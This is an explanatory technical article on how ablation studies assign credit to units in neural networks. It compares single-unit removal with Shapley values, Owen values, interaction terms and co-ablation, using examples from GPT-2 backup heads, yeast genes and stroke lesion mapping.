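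A second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Dixit and colleagues removed the 70 experts with the lowest Shapley values, more than a quarter of the total, and performance fell by 14%. Shapley values may have an advantage here because they give some credit to experts that back each other up, while single-unit effects may give them none. But Dixit and colleagues do not report what happens when the 70 experts are chosen by single-unit effects, so we do not know whether the Shapley ranking did better.

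### How much would single removals have missed?

The Space Invaders study made that comparison and found a large difference. In other systems, the two methods agree much more closely.

One example is a set of genes that help yeast to survive damage from ultraviolet light. Kaufman and colleagues summarised the survival rate with a short formula, in which each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it is knocked out:

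survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

We can calculate both kinds of credit from this formula.

| Gene | Effect of knocking out this gene alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| RAD18 | 1.00 | 0.425 |
| REV3 | 0.61 | 0.247 |
| RAD24 | 0.47 | 0.185 |
| ELG1 | 0.37 | 0.143 |
| Sum | 2.45 | 1.000 |

The effects of the single knockouts add up to far too much because every interaction in the formula is a synergy. Ranking the genes by these effects still gives the same order as the Shapley values, so the combined knockouts would have added nothing here for someone who needed only a ranking.

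In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) compared single and combined knockouts in a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Single knockouts identified 131 genes that affected growth and combined knockouts identified 215, so single knockouts missed at least a third of the relevant genes. But single knockouts found all 101 genes that the cell could not live without, and those genes accounted for about 95% of the total credit.

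That 95% comes partly from how little credit the Shapley value gives to backups. A cell might need 100 essential genes and at least one of two interchangeable genes, A and B. Losing both A and B is as fatal as losing any essential gene. But when genes are added one at a time, A makes a difference only if it comes after all 100 essential genes and before B, which happens in one of every 10,302 orders. Each essential gene gets about a hundred times as much credit as A. Redundant filters in Inception-v3 lose credit for the same reason.

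Deutscher and colleagues then replaced growth with 41 narrower scores, each measuring the cell's ability to make one ingredient, such as a particular amino acid. Single knockouts did much worse on these scores. For some ingredients, they revealed only 20% of the contributing genes, which together had only 40% of the credit. Across all the ingredients, single knockouts linked 148 genes to at least one ingredient, compared with 341 for combined knockouts. The longer list also grouped related ingredients more sensibly. For example, it put the amino acids together, which the list from single knockouts did not.

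The likely reason is that growth requires every ingredient, so a gene is essential if it provides the only route to any of them. But a single ingredient often has several routes. The score can therefore matter as much as the system in determining how much a researcher misses by removing one unit at a time, and a broad score can make single removals look more reliable than they are.

### A test with known answers

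In all of these studies, nobody knew the right division of credit in advance. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* by choosing the answer themselves. They used brain scans of 581 stroke patients, divided the cortex into 41 areas, and made up a brain function that depended on one or two of those areas. They then scored each patient according to the damage to the chosen areas and tested whether different methods could identify those areas.

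Lesion symptom mapping, a standard method, compares the scores of patients with and without damage to one area at a time. MSA analyzes all the areas together, as does a machine-learning method that measures how much worse its predictions of the scores are without information about an area. The table shows the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as contributing or not. In the "all-or-nothing" tests, an area counted as either damaged or intact. In the "graded" tests, the score varied with the amount of damage.

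| Invented function | One area at a time | Machine learning | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two areas is enough, all-or-nothing | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Both areas are needed, all-or-nothing | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of two areas, graded | 33 | 52 | 64 |
| Product of two areas, graded | 33 | 53 | 59 |

The methods that consider all areas together did better in every comparison, although by much less in the graded tests with two areas. In those tests, MSA assigned 18% to 19% of the credit to the wrong areas, compared with 8% to 9% for machine learning and 87% for lesion symptom mapping. In the average of two areas, each area adds the same amount whatever the state of the other, so the two are independent by the usual definition, although Zavaglia and colleagues call this case "redundant".

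These results don't show that combined ablations are better than single ones. In the first row, only one area mattered, so there were no interactions to miss, and removing each area alone would have found it immediately. Lesion symptom mapping failed because strokes follow the blood vessels and tend to damage neighbouring areas together, so an area that doesn't matter seems to matter if it is often damaged along with one that does. Nachev (2014) had argued in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that this pattern of damage, more than the complexity of the brain's networks, is the main reason to analyse all areas together. Researchers who ablate artificial networks don't have this problem because they choose the damage themselves.

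The test may also overstate the accuracy of the two methods that consider all areas together, because Zavaglia and colleagues tried two or three ways of preparing the data for each and kept the most accurate result. Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, add that real deficits rarely depend on only one or two areas. They used another method of this kind, which looks for a small set of areas to explain a deficit. It was almost perfect on an invented deficit with one cause, but on real measurements of attention and spatial ability from 180 patients, it picked out very different areas each time they repeated the analysis on a new random two-thirds of the patients. They also point out that if two areas are nearly always damaged together, no analysis of the scans can reliably identify which one caused the deficit.

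Artificial networks allow a more direct test because a researcher could build one whose redundant and synergistic parts are known from its design. The researcher could then ablate units singly and in combination, rank the units by importance under each method, and compare each ranking with the design.

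## How can credit be given to groups of neurons?

In the five-unit network, A and B each have a Shapley value of 3, and they would have the same values if they worked independently. To learn that either unit alone can produce the pair's full effect, a researcher has to study them as a pair. The three main ways to study groups are to treat a group as a single unit, to measure the part of its joint effect that its members' separate effects don't explain, and to remove one group and look for units that then begin to matter.

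### A group as one player

Every unit larger than a neuron is already a group treated as one player. When researchers ablate an attention head, for example, they replace all its output numbers at once. The Shapley formula works for any such group, but a group's value need not equal the sum of its members' values.

Suppose a network scores 1 if C is intact together with at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. Adding A raises the score to 1 only in the order C, A, B, and adding B does so only in the order C, B, A. Adding C does so in the other four orders. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C, so A and B together get 1/3. If we merge A and B into one player, that player and C are both necessary, so each gets 1/2.

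Merging can also lower a group's credit. If the score required all three units, each would have a value of 1/3, and merging A and B would reduce their combined credit from 2/3 to 1/2.

Whether C should get 2/3 or 1/2 depends on what A and B are. Suppose a network needs both C and one other unit, X, so each gets 1/2. If X is replaced with two identical copies, A and B, either of which is enough, the intact network computes the same thing, but C's Shapley value rises to 2/3. Merging the copies brings it back to 1/2, which seems right if credit should go to functions. If A and B are instead different mechanisms that are interchangeable on this task, the case for 2/3 is stronger, because C is the only unit without a substitute.

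In the Mary-and-John task, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. We can treat the name movers as one player and the backups as another, leaving every other head intact. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28 if they are removed first and by 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 if they are removed second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives the backups 0.66, so the two groups get about the same credit. These values add up to the 1.30 lost when all eleven heads are ablated, which is only part of the full logit difference of 2.57.

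### The Owen value

Merging gives a pair a value but doesn't divide it between the members. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, gives each group a value and divides it among the members. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes it as an average over the order in which groups join and the order in which members join within their group. It therefore uses only the orders in which each group's members join consecutively. If A and B are in one group and C is in another, four of the six possible orders meet this condition.

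| Order | Unit that completes the score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets 1/2, and A and B get 1/4 each. For a network with m groups, where unit i belongs to a group of g units, the general formula is

Owen value of i = the sum, over all sets R of other groups and all sets T of other members of i's group, of w(R) × w(T) × [V(R and T with i) − V(R and T)]

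w(R) = |R|! × (m − |R| − 1)! / m!

w(T) = |T|! × (g − |T| − 1)! / g!

These are the Shapley weights, applied once between groups and once within the group. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) shows that for groups of two, the scores with only one member intact cancel out when we add the members' values, leaving the value the group would have as a single player. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) states that the efficiency, null player and additivity axioms carry over from the Shapley value, but symmetry is guaranteed only within a group.

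Interchangeable units can get unequal shares of the credit when they are in different groups. Suppose any one of units A, B and C is enough to score 6 points. Each then has a Shapley value of 2, but putting A and B in a group gives them 1.5 each and C 3. The choice of groups therefore needs its own justification.

Restricting the orders also reduces the computation. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. For a player in the group of two, the Owen value averages eight marginal contributions, whereas the Shapley value would average 32. In GPT-2 small, treating each layer's 12 heads as a group reduces the number of marginal contributions for one head from about 10⁴³ to about 4 million. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the calculation to groups within groups, with any number of levels. It divides an image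 into regions, then smaller regions and finally pixels. A researcher could do the same with layers, heads and neurons.

### Choosing the groups

Layers, heads and experts are convenient groups because the architecture already defines them, but units that can replace one another may be in different layers. GPT-2's three name mover heads are in layers 9 and 10, and their backups are in layers 9 to 11, so grouping by layer would separate many heads that belong together. Naudot and colleagues recommend the Owen value when several signals belong to the same channel of evidence. For a network, that means grouping units by function, which researchers often don't know in advance.

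Correlated activity is a possible substitute. Units whose activations rise and fall together may carry the same information, but they may also be like D and E, which could be active on exactly the same inputs even though both are necessary to the network's output. Correlation can therefore suggest a group but cannot show whether its members are redundant.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router forms groups by choosing several experts for each token. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts from a record of those choices. A combination's value is the number of times the router chose exactly that combination on a sample of task data. To estimate what one expert adds to a combination, Zhang takes this value and subtracts a scaled count of the observed combinations that contain all the other experts in it. An expert therefore gets less credit if its partners often appear together in other combinations.

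Zhang used these scores to delete 20% or 40% of the experts in three models without retraining, and reports that accuracy remained competitive. The method takes little compute because it never runs the model with an expert ablated. For the same reason, it does not measure how much the experts contribute to good performance. The router may often choose a combination that does not improve the answer. Zhang states that the scores are not exact Shapley values.

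### Interactions between units

Another approach keeps the units separate and gives every set of units its own term. These terms are the multipliers c(R) from the proof that the Shapley value is unique. Researchers call them Möbius terms or Harsanyi dividends, and usually write them as m(T). If V(∅) is zero, m(T) is V(T) minus the terms of all smaller subsets of T. In the five-unit network, only five of the 31 non-empty sets have a nonzero term.

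| Set T | m(T) | Share for each member, m(T)/\|T\| |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | −6 | −3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D and E | 2 | 1 |

A unit's Shapley value is the sum of its shares of the terms m(T), over the groups T that contain it. The proof derived this from the axioms, but averaging over orders also explains it. If we restore the units one at a time in a random order, m(T) enters the score when we restore the last member of T. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/|T| of the term on average.

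Unlike the Shapley values, the terms show how the units interact. The −6 means that A and B are redundant, and the 2 means that D and E work together.

The interaction terms also show when merging units into one player changes their joint credit. In the network that needs C with either A or B, the terms are 1 for A and C, 1 for B and C, and −1 for all three. A and B together receive two-thirds of the −1 as separate units but only half of it as one player, so merging them raises their joint credit by 1/6. Merging changes a group's credit only if some interaction involves at least two members of the group and at least one unit outside it. The five-unit network has no such interaction, so the credit of any group there is the sum of its members' credits.

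### Reporting only the smaller interactions

A network with n units has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so researchers usually report interactions only up to some size, such as pairs, and have to decide what to do with the larger ones. The Shapley-Taylor index leaves terms below the maximum size unchanged and divides each term above that size equally among its subsets of the maximum size. Faith-Shap chooses the numbers that best reproduce the scores of all coalitions, weighting some coalition sizes more than others. Under both rules, the reported numbers add up to the full score.

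The next table applies the two rules, with pairs as the maximum size, to a group of three units worth 6 points in total.

| Units needed for the 6 points | m for each unit, pair and triple | Shapley-Taylor: each unit, each pair | Faith-Shap: each unit, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 6, −6, 6 | 6, −4 | 5, −3 |
| Any two of the three | 0, 6, −12 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 2 | −1, 3 |

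Every unit in all three networks has a Shapley value of 2. The Shapley-Taylor index distinguishes the first network from the other two, and Faith-Shap distinguishes all three. But Faith-Shap assigns zero to every pair in the second network, even though its units interact, because 2 points per unit happens to fit best. Of the methods here, only the full set of Möbius terms preserves all the information about how each network scores.

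Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number is the wrong way to summarize a pair's interaction. Their example is a network that outputs whether an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, so the whole effect belongs to the triple. They prove that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair zero for this network, while an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, gives every pair 1/4 or −1/4. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give these zeros only when they also score triples. If scoring stops at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a third of the triple's term, and Faith-Shap gives each pair half.

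Aghilar and colleagues instead describe each unit with three numbers. They compare its smallest marginal contribution in any coalition, its contribution when added alone, and its largest contribution:

- the unique part is the smallest contribution;
- the redundant part is the contribution alone minus the smallest;
- the synergistic part is the largest contribution minus the contribution alone.

| Unit | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
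|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In an earlier example, unit G was redundant with H and had synergy with K. Comparing G's single-unit effect with its Shapley value showed neither interaction, but the three numbers show both.

Aghilar and colleagues tested ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit in all 1,024 combinations, and report that their method separated redundant backup heads from pairs with synergy. Name mover 9.6 had a negative unique part, so restoring it made the prediction worse in at least one coalition. A weakness of the method is that the smallest and largest contributions may each come from one unusual coalition. The three numbers are also not shares of the network's score.

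### Why the sign convention matters

Many studies of interactions begin with the intact network and look at what happens as units are removed. Let L(R) be the drop in score when the set R is ablated:

L(R) = V(N) − V(N without R)

I(T) = the sum, over all subsets R of T, of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × L(R)

Gong and colleagues use this definition, as do Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. For a pair of units, I is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

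| Pair | m, from intact units | I, from removed units |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (redundant) | −6 | 6 |
| D and E (synergy) | 2 | −2 |

The signs reverse for pairs but not for triples. The two versions also describe different conditions, because m(T) starts from a network with everything ablated, while I(T) leaves every unit outside T intact. For triples, the sign alone doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy under either definition, so a researcher has to look at the pairs as well. For example, the triple's term is 6 under both definitions when any one of three units is enough for 6 points, and also when all three are necessary.

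The names cause further confusion. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and feed-forward neurons in medical language models, separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy because the two effects overlap. D and E produce the same pattern, since removing either one destroys the same 2 points and removing both therefore does less damage than the sum. By the Möbius definition, however, this pattern is synergy. Redundancy makes the joint effect larger than the sum, as it did for the name movers and backups.

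A reversed sign can also change which units a researcher deletes. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) scores a set of heads by the entropy of their attention patterns, a measure of how varied those patterns are. The paper's general definition makes the term for a pair of heads negative when they share information, but its formula for pairs makes the term positive. As a result, sharing information with other heads raises a head's importance, whereas the Shapley value of this score would treat it as redundancy and lower that importance. Deleting the lowest-ranked 20% of GPT-2's heads still did less harm than deleting 20% at random, but this does not show that the ranking divides credit correctly.

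Whatever the convention, interactions within a large group matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' single-unit effects plus the interaction I(T) of every subset T of two or more members. On the Mary-and-John task, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit was gone, the other 118 heads on balance favoured the wrong name, so removing them restored part of the logit difference. Paradoxical lesions in the brain show the same pattern.

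### Finding interactions among 96 heads

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) find important interactions without scoring every coalition. Their method relies on two patterns in language models. Only a few interactions matter much, and an important large interaction usually comes with important smaller ones among the same units. When they listed the most important interactions on two tasks and dropped one member from each, the smaller set was also on the list more than 80% of the time. The units in those tasks were words and image patches, so the patterns might not hold equally well for heads.

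Their method has three main steps:

1. Ablate many random sets of units and record the score each time. Each unit has an even chance of being intact.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to the results. Each tree predicts the score from a series of splits on whether particular units are intact, and each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the largest. In two of their tests, about 200 terms were enough.

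A Fourier term F(T) counts positively if an even number of the units in T are intact and negatively if an odd number are:

V(S) = the sum, over all sets T, of (−1)^(number of units in both S and T) × F(T)

For the 6 points that need A or B, the terms are 4.5 for the empty set and −1.5 each for A, for B, and for the pair. With only A intact, the sum is 4.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 6, as it should be.

These terms are easy to read off a tree, working up from its leaves. Where the tree splits on a unit, the average of the two branches gives the terms without that unit, and half the difference between them gives the terms with it. Another formula turns the result into Möbius terms:

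m(T) = (−2)^|T| × the sum of F(R) over all sets R that contain T

For A and B, this is 4 × (−1.5) = −6, the same as before. Butler and colleagues give similar formulas for the Shapley value and most of the interaction indices, so one set of trees is enough to compute them all.

They tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They examined three layers at a time (the first three, three in the middle and the last three), or 96 heads. For each group of layers, they scored 5,000 random sets of heads by accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They kept another 111 questions for testing. They then used the fitted terms to choose the best set of heads to keep for each of several sizes.

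Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with two alternatives. One was an additive model, which gives each head a single number and ignores interactions. The other took the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size. ProxySPEX chose sets with higher test accuracy than either alternative in all three groups of layers, at every size tested. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the later layers. The paper reports the accuracies only in graphs.

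This is direct evidence that interactions help a researcher choose which heads to keep, but it is less clear how much they reveal about the original network. When Butler and colleagues removed heads, they scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate, which could itself create interactions within that layer. They used the same scaling at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain why interactions grew in later layers. Repeating the test without scaling would show how much it contributes to the interactions.

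The method also depends on what the trees can represent. Trees choose one split at a time, so they have trouble with an interaction that has no effect in smaller sets of units, as in the odd-number example. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten such interactions, each among five units. Redundant pairs such as A and B are easier because their effect also appears in the Fourier terms of the individual units.

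Thies and colleagues have since found a faster way to calculate interactions from the trees without Fourier terms, and report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The sampling correction that improves the values of single units is less useful for interactions, because its noise grows quickly with the size of the interaction. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, so for 96 heads a researcher would usually have to rely on the trees' uncorrected estimates.

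### Removing one group to find another

Researchers who already know some of the units behind a behaviour can ask a narrower question: which other units begin to matter when those are gone? Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a main set M, such as the three name movers. For every other unit u, the method measures the effect of ablating u in the intact network and again with M ablated. The score is the growth between the two:

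growth(u) = size of u's effect with M ablated − size of u's effect in the intact network

In the five-unit network, with A as the main set, B's effect grows from 0 to 6 while C's stays at 4. With D as the main set, E's effect falls from 2 to 0, because E depends entirely on D.

Gong and colleagues measure an effect's size across the model's whole vocabulary instead of using the logit difference, so they don't need to know the right answer to each prompt. They calculate the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises all logits equally counts as zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

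One of the two propositions that support the method states that no score calculated from a unit's activation, gradient and single-unit effect in the intact network can always distinguish a backup from a useless unit. Its proof uses the perfect backup described earlier.

The other proposition identifies what the second measurement adds. In terms of the interactions I, which are defined over removed units,

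u's effect with M ablated = the sum, over all subsets R of M, of I(R with u)

The proof starts from u's effect after the main set M is removed, which is L(M with u) − L(M). When we write both terms as sums of interactions, every interaction without u cancels, leaving one term for u with each subset of M. The term for the empty subset is u's effect when removed alone, so removing M first changes u's effect by the sum of its interactions with all nonempty subsets of M. For B with A as the main set, this sum is I(A,B) = 6.

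The researcher gets this sum without calculating the separate interactions. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the main set, the method needs 283 runs besides the intact one, while measuring only the pairwise interactions would need 567. However, positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum, so zero growth does not prove that a unit is unrelated to the main set.

### Does co-ablation find the known backups?

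Gong and colleagues tested whether the method would rank GPT-2's eight known backup heads above the other 133. They measured success by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Basis of the ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Effect of each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
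| Best score from the intact network, based on gradients | 0.665 |
| Effect of each head with the name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |
| Growth after ablating matched wrong sets | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

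Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. When Gong and colleagues calculated the gradient score in both conditions and took the difference, it reached 0.938, almost the same as their own measure. Dividing one effect by the other instead of subtracting did better, reaching 0.984.

A ranking can have a high area under the curve and still produce a poor shortlist, because there are so few backups to find. The top eight heads by growth included only four of the eight known backups. Some of the other four selected heads may be backups that earlier researchers missed. Freezing the top eight at their intact values after ablating the name movers removed 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for the known backups, so the selected heads do contribute to the repair.

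Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers scored 0.93, which is surprisingly high for a method that removes nothing. This doesn't contradict the proposition about intact networks, which covers only measurements of one unit at a time. But the heads selected by correlation were worse substitutes for the known backups than even random heads. Gong and colleagues removed each selected set along with the name movers and compared the logit difference with the result of removing the known backups. The average gap was 1.79 for the correlated heads, 1.24 for random heads and 0.99 for heads selected by co-ablation. Even the smallest of these gaps is large compared with the full logit difference of 2.57.

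They also added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups, then compared how the circuit and the full network responded to losing the name movers. The difference fell from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly below the published circuit's 0.30. Choosing the eight heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed lowered it further, to 0.18, although only one of those heads was a known backup. A circuit can therefore respond similarly to the full network without containing most of the known backups.

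The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which help to continue repeated sequences, and then ten more heads chosen by each method. In every model, removing the heads chosen by co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads. The damage was 6.70 times as large on average, but it was 6.86 times as large for heads chosen by the best gradient score from the intact network. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, accounts for much of both averages. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, growth was only weakly related to how much repair each head did, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

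The method also needs a main set to start from. The set can be incomplete, since a single name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced the result to 0.74. Overdetermination therefore remains a problem, because it gives the researcher no unit to start from.

For a small model, a researcher could avoid this problem by testing every pair. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing them all would take less than four minutes at the speed Gong and colleagues report for 48 prompts. This would reveal two heads that back each other up, as A and B do. It would still miss a group of three heads if any one of them were enough on its own, because removing any two would change nothing.

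## Why do most studies still test one unit at a time?

Researchers can restrict themselves to single units by ablating only one unit in each run of the network, or by ablating many combinations of units but reporting only one number per unit, such as its Shapley value.

Ablating one unit at a time takes little computing, since testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes only 145 runs, but it misses redundant units such as A and B in the five-unit network. Shapley values also keep the result short by giving one number per unit, but estimating them takes many more runs. A researcher who uses them will notice both A and B, but won't learn that either could do the job alone.

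Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much single-unit tests leave undetermined in an idealised network. Each of its k units outputs one number, which changes linearly with the outputs of earlier units. The score can be any polynomial of degree 3 or less in those numbers, so it has (k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/6 coefficients. Changing one unit at a time, to any number of values, determines only 1 + 3k combinations of these coefficients. With two units that leaves 3 of 10 undetermined (30%), and with five units 40 of 56 (71.4%). By the same formula, the figure for 144 units would be 99.9%. A real network may have few sizeable interactions, in which case most of the undetermined coefficients would be close to zero.

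### How many groups there are

The next table shows the number of possible groups. Its last row uses a figure from *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which counts each neuron of the language model Chinchilla 70B separately at every position of a 1,024-token prompt.

| Units | Single units | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in one layer of GPT-2 small | 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
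| All heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Filters in Inception-v3 | 17,216 | 148 million | 850 billion | a number with 5,183 digits |
| Neurons in Chinchilla 70B, by position | 2.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ | a number with about 800 million digits |

These counts are a poor reason to test only single heads in GPT-2 small. At the speed Gong and colleagues report, testing every triple would take about three hours, though testing every subset would take around 10³⁴ years. Testing all 148 million pairs of filters in Inception-v3 would take somewhere between three days and a month on the 100 machines Ghorbani and Zou used, depending on which of their two figures for the number of evaluations is right. Chinchilla 70B has too many neurons to ablate even one by one.

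### Is there a shortcut to the right group?

If a search could find the right group of neurons directly, there would be no need to score every group. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked when such a search can exist for networks with layers of ordinary neurons. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are removed.

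| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons overlap every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
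| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not another? | fast | unknown |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron known to be essential to it? | fast | unknown |

If a problem is NP-complete, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast way to find answers would also give a fast way to solve every other NP-complete problem, including the number-splitting puzzle from the work on Shapley values. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a quick way to prove a yes in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a failure on every possible input.

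Approximation does not help much. Adolfi and colleagues study the problems of finding the smallest sufficient circuit and the smallest set whose removal changes the output. For both, they rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. They also rule out fast algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the best answer, and three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally be wrong or slow. Both problems remain hard even when the network has only a few layers. Like most results of this type, these depend on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

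However, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easier in practice. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For given inputs, researchers could also translate several of these questions into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often do well on practical problems. If H contains only ten heads, a researcher can try all 1,024 combinations, as Aghilar and colleagues did with heads from the Mary-and-John circuit.

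The results also give no particular reason to stop at single units, because they concern groups of any size. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of units, so testing every pair is slow for a large network but not hard in the sense that these theorems describe.

The last question in the table is easy to answer. If a researcher removes all the units one after another, in any order, some single removal must break the network, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not. The researcher can find such a removal among 144 heads in about eight tests by repeatedly halving the range. The units left just before that removal form a working circuit, and the next unit in the order is essential to it, though the others may be useless.

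*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes stronger guarantees and gives the number of tests each one takes in a network of n units.

| Guarantee about the circuit | How to get it | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unit is essential | Halving | about log n |
| No single unit can go | Repeated passes, removing one unit at a time | up to about n² |
| No group of units can go | Needs tests of groups | can grow exponentially |
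| No smaller circuit exists | Needs a search over all circuits | can grow exponentially |

In one of their examples, a circuit contains three units, v1, v2 and v3. The first computes the right answer, and the other two compute identical signals that cancel. Removing either v2 or v3 alone breaks the circuit, because nothing then cancels the other. Every single-unit test therefore makes the unit look essential, although v1 still works when both v2 and v3 are removed. The brake in the Space Invaders network and the link it opposed were a similar pair.

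Single-unit tests would be enough if adding units to a working circuit never broke it, a condition Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Under this condition, if a researcher could safely remove a whole group, removing any one member alone would also be safe, because putting the others back would not break the circuit. GPT-2 small does not seem to meet this condition on the Mary-and-John task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push the output toward the wrong name when it is ablated.

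Hadad and colleagues count tests carefully because each one takes a lot of computation. They use verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. On small image networks, their circuits still agreed with the network after tiny changes to the image, while circuits chosen from sampled inputs stopped agreeing.

Even a single-unit test is fast only because it covers a sample of cases. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves that deciding whether a system could do without one of its inputs in every possible case is coNP-complete. In one example, a digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its decisions on 510 test images, but reproducing them on every possible combination of block values took 15. Simas studies inputs instead of hidden units, but an ablation experiment has the same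 limitation, since a head that has no effect on 1,000 sentences may matter on the next one.

### Why single-unit scores are so cheap

Researchers can often avoid ablating the units at all. Attribution patching estimates what would happen if a unit's activation on prompt x changed to its activation on a contrasting prompt x′:

estimated change in score = [a(x′) − a(x)] × gradient of the score with respect to a

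The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass, which training also uses, gives the gradients for every unit, so three passes replace 2.7 billion ablations.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from a(x) to a(x′). In the earlier example of saturation, removing one of the two neurons lowers the third neuron's output by 0.047. But with both intact, the slope of the curve is only 0.00012, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.0007.

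Kramár and colleagues found this problem in attention heads, which barely respond to small changes when they already put nearly all their weight on one token. They fix it by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also found units whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers, so a small error in either part can make the estimate far too low. To correct this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. They call the method with both fixes AtP\*.

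Because some errors remain, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to draw up a shortlist of units, and then ablate those units. To limit what the shortlist might miss, they also ablate random sets of the remaining units and compare the average effect of sets that contain a given unit with that of sets that don't. If each unit has only a small chance p of being in a set, the difference approximates the single-unit effect. With p = ½, the same calculation would estimate the Banzhaf value. So even a researcher who wants only single-unit effects may benefit from ablating many units at once.

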